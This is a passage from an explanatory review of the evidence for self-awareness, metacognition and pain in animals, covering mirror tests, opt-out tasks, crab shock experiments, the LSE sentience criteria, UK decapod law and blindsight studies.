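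The result is surprising because octopus arms mostly work without help from vision, and the octopus brain lacks the orderly maps of the body found in the mammalian cortex. It suggests that the brain still combines sight, touch and posture to work out which arm belongs to the octopus. Cadete and Longo think the range of coordinated reactions makes conscious awareness more likely, but they acknowledge that octopuses may have sophisticated defences without anything like our feeling of owning a body. People can tell us that the rubber hand feels like theirs, and we have no such reports from octopuses.

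The evidence for a "rubber tail illusion" in mice is weaker than headlines suggest. In *Rubber tail illusion is weakened*, Wada, Ide and colleagues (2019) stroked a mouse's tail and a rubber tail, either in time or out of time with each other, then grasped the rubber one and watched whether the mouse turned or pulled back its head. Averaged over all 15 days, the timing made no significant difference. They then looked at the run of 21 trials in which the timing made the most difference for each mouse. On a scale from 0 (no reaction) to 1 (an immediate full reaction), normal mice in those runs scored 0.41 after strokes in time and 0.32 after strokes out of time.

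Choosing the best stretch for each mouse exaggerates any effect, so they also shuffled the data 1,000 times and repeated the procedure. Only 7 of the shuffled sets gave a larger difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In *Rubber tail illusion is not obvious*, Wada, Shinoda and Uchino (2026) later found a small difference (0.58 against 0.51) in 13 normal mice without selecting trials. Most of the reaction therefore did not depend on the timing. In the 2019 experiments, mice scored 0.38 even when nobody had stroked either tail, perhaps because a hand closing on something nearby is alarming.

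Scimex's *Mice can fall for the 'rubber hand illusion' too* reports a separate experiment in which mice reacted more strongly when a false forelimb looked real than when a white cube replaced it. Mice probably combine sight and touch to locate their bodies, but the tail experiments show only a modest effect.

### Chimpanzees and the mark test

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave four young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they behaved as if they had met another chimpanzee. After a few days they began to use the mirror to pick food from their teeth and look at parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye above one eyebrow and on the opposite ear.

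When the chimpanzees woke up, they hardly touched the marks until Gallup brought back the mirror. Then they touched the marks many times, and sometimes looked at or sniffed their fingers afterwards. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror showed no interest in their marks, and neither did monkeys that had spent a long time with a mirror. The chimpanzees couldn't have been reacting to how the dye felt or smelled, so Gallup concluded that they recognised themselves.

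The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that the chimpanzees may have touched their faces more in the second period because the anaesthetic was wearing off. In 1997 Daniel Povinelli and colleagues checked this by comparing how often chimpanzees touched marked and unmarked parts of the face. They touched mainly the marked parts, which Heyes's explanation doesn't predict.

Other great apes, dolphins, elephants and magpies have also passed, but often in small numbers. One of three elephants touched its mark in 2006, and two of five magpies passed in 2008. A later repeat of the magpie experiment found no evidence of self-recognition. Even many chimpanzees fail, especially very young and old ones.

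Training can change how an animal does on the mirror test. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at spots on their own bodies and, separately, to use a mirror to find spots on a wall. The pigeons then pecked towards a spot on their own bodies that they could see only in the mirror. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys with a laser that irritated the skin where it shone, so that the monkeys learned to link what they saw in the mirror to what they felt. Afterwards, five of the seven monkeys touched painless marks and used the mirror to inspect themselves, while untrained monkeys still failed the test.

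The pigeons show that passing the mirror test doesn't always require insight, but their training had rewarded them for nearly every step. The monkeys are more interesting because they went on to use the mirror in ways nobody had taught them. They may have had an adequate body model all along and lacked only the link between it and the mirror.

### Cleaner wrasse

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. Since 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues have argued that these fish also pass the mark test. When the fish first saw a mirror, they attacked it. Over the next few days they attacked less and did odd things in front of it, such as swimming upside down. The experimenters then injected a brown mark, which looked like a parasite, under the skin of the throat. A wrasse can't touch the mark with a hand, so the experimenters watched whether it scraped its throat on the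 tank floor.

| Year | What the fish saw | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Itself in a mirror, with a brown mark | 3 of 4 |
| 2022 | Itself in a mirror, with a brown mark | 14 of 14 |
| 2022 | Itself in a mirror, with a blue or green mark | None |
| 2023 | A photograph of itself with a brown mark | 6 of 8 |

Gallup wasn't convinced by the first experiment. He and James Anderson argued that the injection might irritate the skin, and that a fish that eats parasites has special reasons to react to a brown spot. It might mistake the reflection for another fish and scrape its own throat to draw that fish's attention to the parasite.

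Later experiments resolved some of these doubts. Fish with the usual brown mark didn't scrape themselves without a mirror. They did scrape without one when the experimenters injected the mark deeper, where it probably irritated them. Seeing another fish with a brown mark didn't make them scrape. In the 2023 study, fish that had got used to mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. They also attacked pictures of a stranger's face on their own body, but not of their own face on a stranger's body. Kohda and colleagues concluded that the fish have a mental image of their own faces.

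In 2024 Taiga Kobayashi, Kohda and others showed photographs of slightly larger and slightly smaller fish to wrasse. Before the wrasse had seen a mirror, they attacked both. Afterwards they were less willing to attack the larger ones, so they may have used the mirror to learn their own size. In 2025 Shumpei Sogawa, Kohda and colleagues marked wrasse that had never seen a mirror. The fish began scraping the marks within hours of getting a mirror, rather than after days of practice. Some dropped bits of shrimp in front of the mirror, apparently to see what the reflection would do.

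The irritation and signalling explanations now look unlikely, and a wrasse seems able to use a mirror to find out that there is something on its own throat. Its failure with blue and green marks suggests that it cares about parasites rather than its appearance in general. This does little to weaken the case for self-recognition, since an animal can recognise itself without caring about a coloured mark.

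It is less clear what the fish understands. The fish may have learned that the image moves when it moves, and so connected places on the image with places on its body. It might not attack a photograph of its own face only because the face has become familiar. Nearly all of these results come from one group of researchers and their collaborators, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The primatologist Frans de Waal had similar doubts about the mark in the first fish study, but he rejected Gallup's view that an animal either has self-awareness or doesn't. De Waal compared self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer. Many monkeys fail the mark test, for example, yet they don't treat their reflections quite like strangers, and they can learn to use mirrors to find food. In his view, these monkeys and the wrasse may partly understand mirrors, without the spontaneous interest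 in their own bodies that apes show.

### What passing and failing show

Gallup thinks an animal that passes the mirror test has a concept of itself, which it can use to understand the minds of others. But to pass, an animal only has to connect the image with its own body and notice that something about it is unusual. Heyes argued that this takes no more of a self-concept than not bumping into things does. That probably goes too far, since the animal must use an image in front of it to locate a spot on its own head. But it could do this with a very good body model and no awareness of its thoughts or its past.

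Using a mirror doesn't require an animal to recognise itself. Kieseler, Maechler and colleagues (2026) report that three octopuses learned to find a reward outside their line of sight using a mirror, for which they had to relate the reflection to the layout of the tank.

Failing the test shows even less than passing it, because an animal can fail for many reasons. Khvatov points out that some animals rely mainly on senses other than sight, can't reach the mark, or may have no interest in removing it. Elephants, for instance, often cover themselves in mud and dust. People who have a sense of self can fail for similar reasons. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children, aged between one and a half and six, passed a version of the test. Many just stood and looked at their reflections.

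A dog might recognise itself better by smell than by sight. In a 2017 study, Alexandra Horowitz let dogs sniff canisters of urine, and they spent longer on their own when she had added another smell to it. The added smell is like the mark on the face in the mirror test, but dogs sniff most unfamiliar smells for longer. To show self-recognition convincingly, we would need to find that dogs respond more to a change in their own smell than to an equally strange change in another familiar dog's smell.

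The same problems affect tests on insects. Chittka and colleagues say that ants have reportedly passed the mark test, but without suitable controls. Paper wasps, which can recognise one another's faces, touched the mirror more when they had a visible mark, but didn't direct their grooming at it. They may have thought they were looking at a stranger. Chittka and colleagues also ask why a mark is necessary. An animal that explores its reflection and then stops treating it as another animal may have worked out something about itself. But it may simply have lost interest, which is why experimenters use the mark.

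### Knowing when one doesn't know

Mirror tests examine what an animal knows about its body, while opt-out tests are meant to show whether it knows anything about its own mind. In an opt-out test, the animal gets a good reward for a right answer, nothing or something unpleasant for a wrong one, and a small but certain reward for declining to answer. If it can tell when it is unsure, it should decline mostly when it would have been wrong. It should also do worse on trials where the experimenters don't let it decline than on trials where it chooses to answer, because it has to answer even when it is unsure.

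In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal tried this with rats, which had to classify a sound lasting between 2 and 8 seconds as short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining to answer earned three. The rats declined more often when the sound's length was near the middle of the range. On the difficult sounds, they were more accurate when they had chosen to answer than when they were forced to.

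J. David Smith and colleagues soon showed that rats could do this without monitoring their own certainty. Suppose each option attracts the rat to some degree, depending on how often it has paid off for similar sounds. With invented numbers, the attractions might look like this:

| Length of sound | "Short" | "Long" | Decline | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 1 | 5 | Answers "short" |
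| 4 seconds | 4 | 4 | 5 | Declines |
| 8 seconds | 1 | 10 | 5 | Answers "long" |

The rat declines middle-length sounds just because neither answer has been rewarded much for them. This also explains why it does better when it can decline. The same sound seems a little longer or shorter on different occasions. When a difficult sound happens to seem clearly short, the rat answers and is usually right, and when it seems to be in the middle, the rat declines. If it can't decline, it has to guess in those cases.

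Robert Hampton had already designed a test for monkeys that avoids much of this problem. In his 2001 experiment, two rhesus monkeys saw a picture, which then disappeared. After a delay, and before seeing the test, each monkey chose whether to take it. A monkey that took the test had to pick the original picture out of four. A correct choice earned a peanut, while declining the test earned a less tasty pellet.

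Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when Hampton made them take it. They also declined the test more often when he hadn't shown them a picture. There was no difficult picture in front of them to avoid when they chose, so they must have been using something internal, most likely the strength of the memory. In 2007 Nate Kornell and colleagues trained two monkeys to bet on whether they had answered correctly. The monkeys learned to bet on one kind of task and then bet sensibly on a memory task, which is hard to explain if they had only learned which stimuli to avoid.

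There is better evidence for rats too. In 2014 Armin Lak and colleagues had rats decide which of two smells was stronger in a mixture, then wait for a reward that came after an unpredictable delay. Rats tended to wait longer when they had chosen correctly. When the experimenters silenced part of the frontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer matched their accuracy. So a rat's brain seems to track how reliable a decision is through a process partly separate from making the decision.

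In one well-known opt-out test, described by Chittka and colleagues, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron gave honeybees visual choices of varying difficulty, with sugar for a right answer and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The bees could also leave without choosing. They left more often when the choice was difficult, which improved their success rate, and they did the same in a new task. But the bees could see the stimuli when they decided to leave, so they may have learned to avoid those that often led to quinine. That learning could have carried over to the new task if it looked similar enough. A version of Hampton's test, in which the bees had to decide after the stimulus had gone, would be more informative.

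Even Hampton's monkeys may not meet the strictest theories' requirements for consciousness. A weak memory can make an animal hesitate, look again or take the safe option even if the animal doesn't represent the memory *as* a memory. The monkeys' choices depended on how much they remembered, but we can't tell whether a monkey that declined the test had anything like the thought "I've forgotten" or was just less inclined to take it.

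## Do crabs feel pain?

Crabs and other decapods are a good test case because they seem to meet the criteria of the most inclusive of the three positions but not those of the strictest. A fiddler crab keeps track of a burrow it can't see, and hermit crabs quickly adjust when their outline changes, but nobody has found any sign that a decapod thinks about its own mind. If crabs feel pain, an animal can feel pain with little or no ability to reflect.

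### Why reacting to harm isn't enough

If you touch a hot stove, your hand starts to move before you feel pain. Nociceptors, the sensory receptors that respond to damaging heat, chemicals or pressure, trigger a reflex that would work just as well if you felt nothing. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* to explain why pulling away from harm is poor evidence of pain. A crab that jerks its leg away from acid shows only nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by these receptors.

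The biologist Robert Elwood has run many of the experiments on crabs. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025), he asks what pain could add to a reflex. A reflex stops immediate damage, while pain should also help an animal protect a wound and avoid the same danger later. So he looks for animals that guard an injury, quickly learn to avoid the place where it happened, or give up something valuable to escape. None of this behaviour is a reflex, but it could still happen without feeling, and Elwood accepts that we can't know whether crustaceans feel pain.

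### Shocks and shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer periwinkle shells to top shells. In 2009 Mirjam Appel and Elwood put wires in the shells and gave the crabs shocks of increasing voltage. On average, crabs left periwinkle shells at 17.7 volts and top shells at 15.0. In a second experiment, Elwood and Appel gave crabs ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart, and 4 of 33 left periwinkle shells, compared with 8 of 22 in top shells.

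A reflex shouldn't depend on how good the shell is, so the crabs may have weighed the shock against the loss of the shell. But the statistical evidence is weak. Researchers usually accept a difference if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Birch and colleagues point out that the second result only just passes, at 4.7 per cent. The first passes, at 4.65 per cent, only because the researchers tested for a difference in one direction. Testing for a difference in either direction, which is more usual, gives 9.3 per cent.

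The wires might also have touched the crabs more closely in top shells, making the shocks stronger. Crabs in top shells should then have flinched at lower voltages too, but the type of shell made no difference to the voltage at which they first flinched.

Most of the crabs in the second experiment didn't leave their shells. When Elwood and Appel offered them a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock, they approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it more briefly and were more likely to move in. In a later experiment, shocked crabs still inspected a new shell less thoroughly a day after the shocks. Elwood concludes that the shocked crabs valued their old shells less. Their behaviour can't be a reflex, since the shocks had already ended, though the crabs might just have stayed agitated and done everything in a hurry.

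In 2016 Barry Magee and Elwood found that the smell of a predator made hermit crabs more reluctant to leave their shells when shocked, even at 25 volts. However, a strong smell of mussels, which are food, had the same effect, so the crabs may have been responding to any strong smell rather than comparing two dangers.

Shore crabs provide a better example of a trade-off. In 2024 Stuart Barr and Elwood varied the brightness of an arena and the strength of the shock in its dark shelter (0, 6 or 12 volts). After fifteen trials, crabs were more likely to enter the shelter when the light was bright and the shock was weak. They had to decide before the next shock came, so they must have used some memory of the earlier shocks.

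This is the kind of evidence that would support Klein and Barron's theory, because it suggests that a crab can compare two bad things on a common scale. But the crab may not use such a scale. The nematode *C. elegans* tolerates more danger when it is hungry simply because hunger weakens its detection of threats. Bright light might similarly weaken a crab's reluctance to enter the shelter.

### Learning where the shocks are

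In 2013 Magee and Elwood put shore crabs in a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at each end. For each crab, one shelter delivered shocks. After a single shock, most crabs went back to the same shelter on the next trial. From the third trial on, crabs that had just had a shock tended to switch shelters more often than those that hadn't. Crabs that left a shelter during a trial usually crossed the light to reach the safe one.

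The press release for this result, *'Shell-shocked' crabs can feel pain* (2013), claims more than the experiment could show. Birch and colleagues note that the difference in switching was statistically significant after only five of the ten later trials. Crabs shocked in both of the first two trials were also no more likely to switch than crabs shocked once, which is odd if each shock taught them that the shelter was dangerous. And when the experimenters changed the crabs' starting position and swapped the visual signs above the shelters, they found that the crabs had learned which way to walk rather than what the bad shelter looked like.

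In a follow-up, Magee and Elwood used a barrier to limit crabs to one shelter per trial, alternating between the shelter where they were shocked and the safe one. When the researchers then removed the barrier and turned off the shocks, the crabs showed no preference, with 36 of 66 choosing the safe shelter. During training, though, they had become quicker to leave the shelter after a shock. Birch and colleagues don't treat the lack of preference as strong evidence against learning, because the task was harder. Honeybees also find it harder to learn to tell two things apart when they meet them one at a time.

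The best evidence of this kind of learning comes from Héctor Maldonado's laboratory in Buenos Aires, which studied a different crab, *Neohelice*. In a 1992 experiment, some crabs received shocks in a light compartment, and others received them in a dark one. A day later, the first group took longer than the second to enter the light compartment. Stress or exhaustion can't explain this, because both groups had received the same shocks. In a similar experiment with food, crabs that had eaten in the light compartment entered it sooner than crabs that had eaten in the dark one.

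### Guarding an injury

Crabs also direct some behaviour at the injured part of the body. In 2012 Dyuizen and colleagues injected formalin, an irritant, into one claw of Asian shore crabs. The crabs rubbed the injured claw, and when they walked they touched the ground with the other claw about four times as often. A fifth of them shed the injured claw, but no crab injected with salt water did.

To rub the claw that was harmed, a crab has to register where the harm is, so the rubbing may involve a simple body model. It is weaker evidence that the crab feels pain, because circuits below the forebrain can direct an animal to an injury. A rat licks an injected paw even after surgery has disconnected its forebrain.

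If pain makes crabs guard an injury, a painkiller should make them do it less. Barr and Elwood injected acetic acid into one leg of each shore crab, after giving some of the crabs morphine. The crabs rubbed the leg, held it off the ground and sometimes shed it, and morphine did not affect these responses. In earlier studies, morphine seemed to reduce crabs' reactions to shocks, but Elwood now thinks it only made them move less.

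Crabs might control pain with other chemicals, so morphine's failure doesn't show that they feel none. But Elwood admits that if morphine had worked, researchers would have counted it as evidence of pain. Its failure is therefore some evidence against pain.

### Anxious crayfish and pessimistic bees

In 2014 Pascal Fossat and colleagues reported experiments with 267 crayfish in a cross-shaped maze that had two lit arms and two dark ones. Crayfish prefer the dark, but they normally explore the lit arms too. After exposure to electric fields, they became much less willing to enter the light. Their brains contained more serotonin, and injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish also made them avoid the light.

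The experimenters then gave stressed crayfish chlordiazepoxide, a drug that doctors prescribe for anxiety, and the crayfish explored the lit arms again. The drug didn't lower their serotonin, so it probably blocked a later step in the process. A 2017 study from the same laboratory found the same pattern in crayfish that another crayfish had harassed.

*Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues, 2026) calls this anxiety rather than fear because nothing in the maze threatens the crayfish at the time. The large samples and the drug's effect make these some of the most reliable results on decapods. They show that stress changes how a crayfish responds to risk, and that the chemistry partly resembles ours. However, stress could simply make the crayfish more sensitive to threats without making it feel anxious.

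Results on serotonin also vary between experiments. Fluoxetine, an antidepressant that leaves more serotonin active between neurons, made striped shore crabs spend less time in the dark, although one might have expected them to spend more time there based on the crayfish results.

Baciadonna and colleagues define emotions mainly by what they do. An emotion outlasts its cause, is stronger when the cause is stronger, carries over to other situations and affects the whole animal. They leave conscious feeling aside and note that images people don't consciously see can trigger emotions. So even good evidence of emotion in this sense doesn't show that an animal feels anything.

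Much of the recent work on insects tests for judgement bias, the tendency of people in a bad mood to expect the worst when something is ambiguous. In one experiment, honeybees learned that one mixture of two smells meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. The experimenters then shook half of the bees for a minute, to imitate an attack on the hive, and offered all of them mixtures in between. The shaken bees were less likely than the others to extend their tongues to the mixtures that resembled the one paired with quinine. They may have become pessimistic, or the shaking may just have made them better at telling smells apart.

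In another experiment, an unexpected drop of sugar made bumblebees approach ambiguous colours faster. Caroline Strang and Felicity Muth later argued that the sugar changed how far the bees generalised from the colours they had learned. When the two researchers changed the training to prevent this, the effect disappeared.

A newer version of the judgement bias test requires each bee to choose between two rewarded chambers, so a bee can't appear pessimistic merely by holding back. Shaken bumblebees were less likely than other bees to choose the chamber associated with the larger reward. Researchers have tried judgement bias tests on only three kinds of invertebrate, all insects, and a test on crabs would be useful.

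### Signals that reach the crab's brain

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence that crabs have nociceptors. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, a 2018 review, notes that nobody had identified one in any crustacean.

Kasiouras, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Putative Nociceptive Responses in a Decapod Crustacean*, looked for nerve responses to harmful stimuli in 20 shore crabs. They immobilised each crab with a drug, cut a small window in its shell, and put electrodes in its brain or in the nerve tissue that connects the brain to the rest of the body. They then dabbed acetic acid on the eyes, antennae and soft joints, or pressed them with fine hairs that exert a known force.

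The researchers recorded 121 responses to acid and 34 to pressure, from 32 areas of the body. Responses to acid lasted longer but were weaker. Mussel juice produced no response, which suggests that the crabs weren't just tasting the acid.

The responses to pressure may have been responses to ordinary touch. The eyes and legs responded to a force of 0.008 grams, which is less than a tenth of the force needed to activate a trout's nociceptors and is unlikely to do damage. The electrodes also recorded many neurons at once, so Kasiouras and colleagues couldn't identify individual nociceptors. Still, the experiment shows that signals about a harmful chemical reach the crab's brain, which is presumably necessary for pain.

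### The eight criteria

The 2021 review by Birch and colleagues, which the British government commissioned from the London School of Economics, assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria. For each criterion, the reviewers stated how confident they were that a group of animals met it, based on how much evidence there was and how reliable it was:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
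|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| 2. Has brain regions that combine the senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Has nerve pathways from nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low | Low |
| 4. Reacts differently to harm under painkillers, similar drugs or the body's own chemicals | High | Very high | Medium | Medium |
| 5. Weighs harm against reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
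| 6. Protects the injured part of its body | Very high | Very high | Medium | Low |
| 7. Learns to associate harm with other things, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low | Low |
| 8. Values painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |

They then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high. Seven or eight count as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", three or four as "substantial", and two as "some". With one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". Octopuses get seven and true crabs get five. Hermit crabs and their relatives get three, as do crayfish and clawed lobsters. Caridean shrimps, which include the glass prawn, get two, and penaeids, the main group of farmed shrimps, get one.

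A low grade doesn't mean an animal probably lacks the feature. Birch and colleagues found no group of decapods or cephalopods that clearly failed any criterion. True crabs scored higher than shrimps largely because people have studied them more. Five studies suggested that crabs protect an injured part, for example, and Maldonado's group had spent years on crab learning. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* points out that researchers have barely studied shrimps. Crabs did no better than shrimps on the eighth criterion, because nobody had tested whether any decapod will seek out a painkiller.

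The few experiments on shrimps suggest that they may feel pain. Shrimp farmers often destroy a female's eyestalk to make her breed. In a 2004 experiment, 22 of 30 whiteleg shrimps swam erratically after this procedure, but only 1 of 30 did so when given a local anaesthetic first. The anaesthetic may have prevented pain, but it would also reduce a reflex that involved no pain.

True crabs might get different grades today. The recordings by Kasiouras and colleagues strengthen the case that crabs meet the third criterion, and Barr and Elwood's experiment with light and shocks strengthens the case that they meet the fifth. The grade for the fourth looks too high, because it rested partly on the studies in which morphine seemed to work.

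Birch and colleagues call their scheme a rule of thumb and say that the criteria aren't equally important. Having nociceptors is weak evidence, because many animals that feel nothing could have them. It would be much more persuasive if an injured animal worked to get a painkiller. Elwood adds that the criteria leave out lasting changes in what an animal wants, such as the shocked hermit crabs' greater interest in new shells.

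### The sceptics

B. K. Diggles, Brian Key and others who doubt that fish feel pain also doubt that crustaceans do. Much of what follows about their position comes from Elwood, one of the main researchers they criticize.

Their best-known example of a failed replication concerns glass prawns. In 2008 Barr, Elwood and colleagues brushed acid or caustic soda onto one antenna of each prawn, and the prawns groomed it and rubbed it against the tank. They did this less if they had first received benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. But Birch and colleagues note that benzocaine itself made 37 of 72 prawns flick their tails to escape, so the prawns may have groomed and rubbed less just because they were tired.

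In 2010 Puri and Faulkes tried stronger acids and bases on two other species of shrimp and one of crayfish, and saw almost no grooming in response to anything (*Do Decapod Crustaceans Have Nociceptors for Extreme pH?*). Elwood replies that they used different species, a different design and only 17 to 24 animals per analysis, while the original study used 144.

The small samples don't explain much of the failure, because even 20 animals should have shown some grooming if it were common. A difference between species or methods is more plausible, and other experiments have since found that shore crabs and glass prawns react to irritating chemicals. The failure is therefore a reason for caution about shrimps in general, but it doesn't greatly weaken the case for crabs.

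In 2019 Diggles described the evidence as a few disputed studies on small numbers of animals. Elwood replied that 13 experiments from his laboratory had used an average of about 92 animals each. That answers the complaint about sample size, but so many of the studies come from one group that more independent replications would help. The crayfish and *Neohelice* experiments are especially valuable because other laboratories did them.

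Some crabs remember where they got a shock, or still behave differently a day later. For these crabs at least, the evidence is now clearly against another claim sceptics make, that crustaceans respond to harm only by reflex. But it doesn't show that the crabs feel pain. People make some choices under the influence of things they never consciously perceived, and a crab might make all of its choices that way.

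Decapods lack the brain regions involved in human pain, and the sceptics' last main argument is that a different structure can't do the same job. Elwood replies that humans, octopuses and crabs can all see, although their brains are very different.

This is a good answer to the claim that only one kind of brain could produce pain, but it doesn't show that a crab's brain does. We can check whether a crab sees by watching how it uses light, but to check whether it feels pain, we would first need to know which uses of information about harm require feeling. The theories disagree about that. Key requires a brain to be aware of its own processing, which would exclude crabs however well they learned.

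Crabs may well feel pain, and the evidence is better for them than for shrimps. Some sceptics want scientists to avoid the word "pain" unless they can prove that an animal is sentient, but nobody can prove that for a dog either.

### Decapods in British law

In 2021 the British government proposed a law to recognise vertebrates as sentient. It commissioned the review to help decide whether to add decapods and cephalopods. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government extended the bill to both groups on 19 November. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

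The Act doesn't regulate how people kill crabs. Birch and colleagues had recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive without stunning them first, where a more humane method was available. English regulations from 2015 already required people to avoid causing unnecessary pain when killing an animal, but it was unclear which methods cause crabs pain.

Sources conflict on whether live boiling is now illegal in the UK. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the UK in a 2026 list of countries that have banned it, without naming a law. In February 2025, Elwood wrote that Parliament had passed no specific protections for decapods since the 2022 Act.

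How long a crab might suffer in boiling water depends on its size. Elwood cites measurements on dead animals in which boiling water took 161 seconds to heat an edible crab's main nerve centre to 26 °C, the temperature at which researchers presume the crab becomes insensible. A small prawn took about 9 seconds. An electric stunner makes an edible crab unresponsive within one second.

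## Which behaviours count as evidence of experience

A shore crab that avoids a shelter where it got a shock has learned something, but it may not have felt the shock. A bee that finds its way home, or a wrasse that scrapes its throat after looking in a mirror, may also do so without experiencing anything. Such behaviour is weaker evidence of experience if an animal could do the same thing without it.

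In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley described experiments in which a frog's reflexes stayed much the same after it had lost large parts of its brain. He concluded that experience has no effect on behaviour, even in people. William James replied in 1890 that it would then be a strange coincidence that burning hurts and breathing doesn't. Natural selection could link pain to what harms the body and pleasure to what helps it only if these feelings change what an animal does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument still holds up well. It is a good reason to think that feelings affect behaviour, but it doesn't show which behaviours depend on them. To find out, researchers compare what people can do with and without awareness.

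### Blindsight

People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often guess correctly where a light in that area is or which way it is moving. They can do this because signals from their eyes still reach undamaged parts of the brain. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, describes a patient who reported no vision at all but walked down a long corridor, avoiding the barriers researchers had put in his way.

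Some people with blindsight can steer around obstacles they report not seeing, which shows that some visually guided behaviour needs no reported experience. A sceptic can argue that a crab can also avoid obstacles without seeing them consciously. But blindsight is much poorer than normal sight, and patients rarely use it unless someone asks them to guess, so it doesn't show that all visually guided behaviour could occur without reported experience.

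Blindsight might also be faint conscious vision that patients don't report. Suppose a patient's brain scores each place for how likely a light is to be there. An empty place usually scores 2 and a place with a light scores 4, but the patient says "I see it" only when the score reaches 6. He will say he sees nothing, but if he has to choose a place, he will usually pick the right one. The philosopher Ian Phillips defends an explanation of this kind.

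*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* tests this explanation by separating how well an animal can detect a target from how willing it is to report one. The monkeys were worse at detecting a target than at locating it, even after the analysis corrected for that willingness, so caution alone doesn't explain their blindsight. However, they could still detect targets to some extent, as could the human patient G.Y., and psychologists usually take that as a sign of some remaining awareness.

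Monkeys with undamaged brains can show a similar split. In 2014 Andersen, Basile and Hampton trained five rhesus monkeys to touch the place where an object had briefly appeared and to indicate whether there had been an object. When a second image masked the object strongly enough, the monkeys could no longer tell whether it had been there, but they still touched the right place more often than expected by chance. Like the results from Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys, which had blindsight on one side, this resembles the human pattern, but it doesn't show that the monkeys consciously saw the objects they did detect.

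People seem to do many other things without awareness. *In search for consciousness in animals* (Nieder, 2022) gives the example of driving to work while barely noticing the road, and concludes that we should assume complex behaviour doesn't require consciousness unless we have evidence that it does. The driving example is weaker evidence than blindsight, because the driver may have experienced the road and immediately forgotten it.

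### Cues that have opposite effects

An animal may do worse with a fainter or briefer image simply because the image gives it less information. Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues therefore looked for a task in which an image has one effect when people consciously see it and the opposite effect when they don't.

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which 36 people looked for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. Before each choice, a star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. People who could see the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When the star was too brief for them to notice, they chose correctly less than half the time, so it must have drawn them towards the wrong chest.

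Rhesus monkeys did the same. With the brief stars they were right only 43.5 per cent of the time, and they showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. In a second task, the experimenters measured how quickly people and monkeys located a target that always appeared opposite the star. Across the experiments, they compared four monkeys with 145 people:

| | Star lasts 250 milliseconds | Star lasts 17 or 33 milliseconds |
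|---|---|---|
| What people report | Most see the star | They don't see the star |
| Speed of people and monkeys, compared with uninformative stars | Faster | Slower |

*Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) concludes that monkeys, like people, have two modes of awareness. But the strength of the signal could also explain the result. Perhaps any flash attracts a monkey's attention, but only a longer one leaves a strong enough trace for the monkey to learn the rule and override the attraction. Neither process would have to be conscious.

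The experimenters checked this in people by telling some of them about the brief stars partway through. Many then reported seeing the stars and did nearly as well as people who had seen the longer ones, although the brightness and duration of the brief stars hadn't changed. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, point out that nobody can run this check on a monkey. We can assume that monkeys resemble us here because their brains are so similar to ours, but we can't assume it of bees or crabs. The check isn't perfect even in people, because someone who knows about the stars will pay more attention to them, which could strengthen the signal in the brain.

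In *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, Hampton (2021) argues that the experiment adds another parallel between monkeys and people, but that we still lack an explanation of why the task should require consciousness. People can learn complex movements and the patterns of an artificial grammar unconsciously, so it would be odd if they needed consciousness just to look away from a star. Hampton is right that we need an explanation, but the opposite effects still make this better evidence than a task that monkeys merely do less well when the image is hard to see.

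### Crows that report what they saw

In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues published an experiment with two carrion crows. On some trials a faint light appeared, and on others nothing did. After a delay, a coloured signal told the crow how to report what it had seen:

| | First colour | Second colour |
|---|---|---|
| The crow saw a light | Move head | Keep still |
| The crow saw no light | Keep still | Move head |

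During the delay, a crow had to remember whether there had been a light. It couldn't prepare a movement instead, because it didn't yet know whether it would have to move. Some lights were barely visible, so the crows sometimes missed them and sometimes reported a light when there was none.

The experimenters recorded from single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a forebrain region that birds seem to use much as mammals use the prefrontal cortex. At first the neurons' activity mainly reflected how bright the light was. Later it predicted what the crow would report, even across trials with equally faint light. Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, infers that bird brains can carry out the computations for consciousness in a similar way to primate brains.

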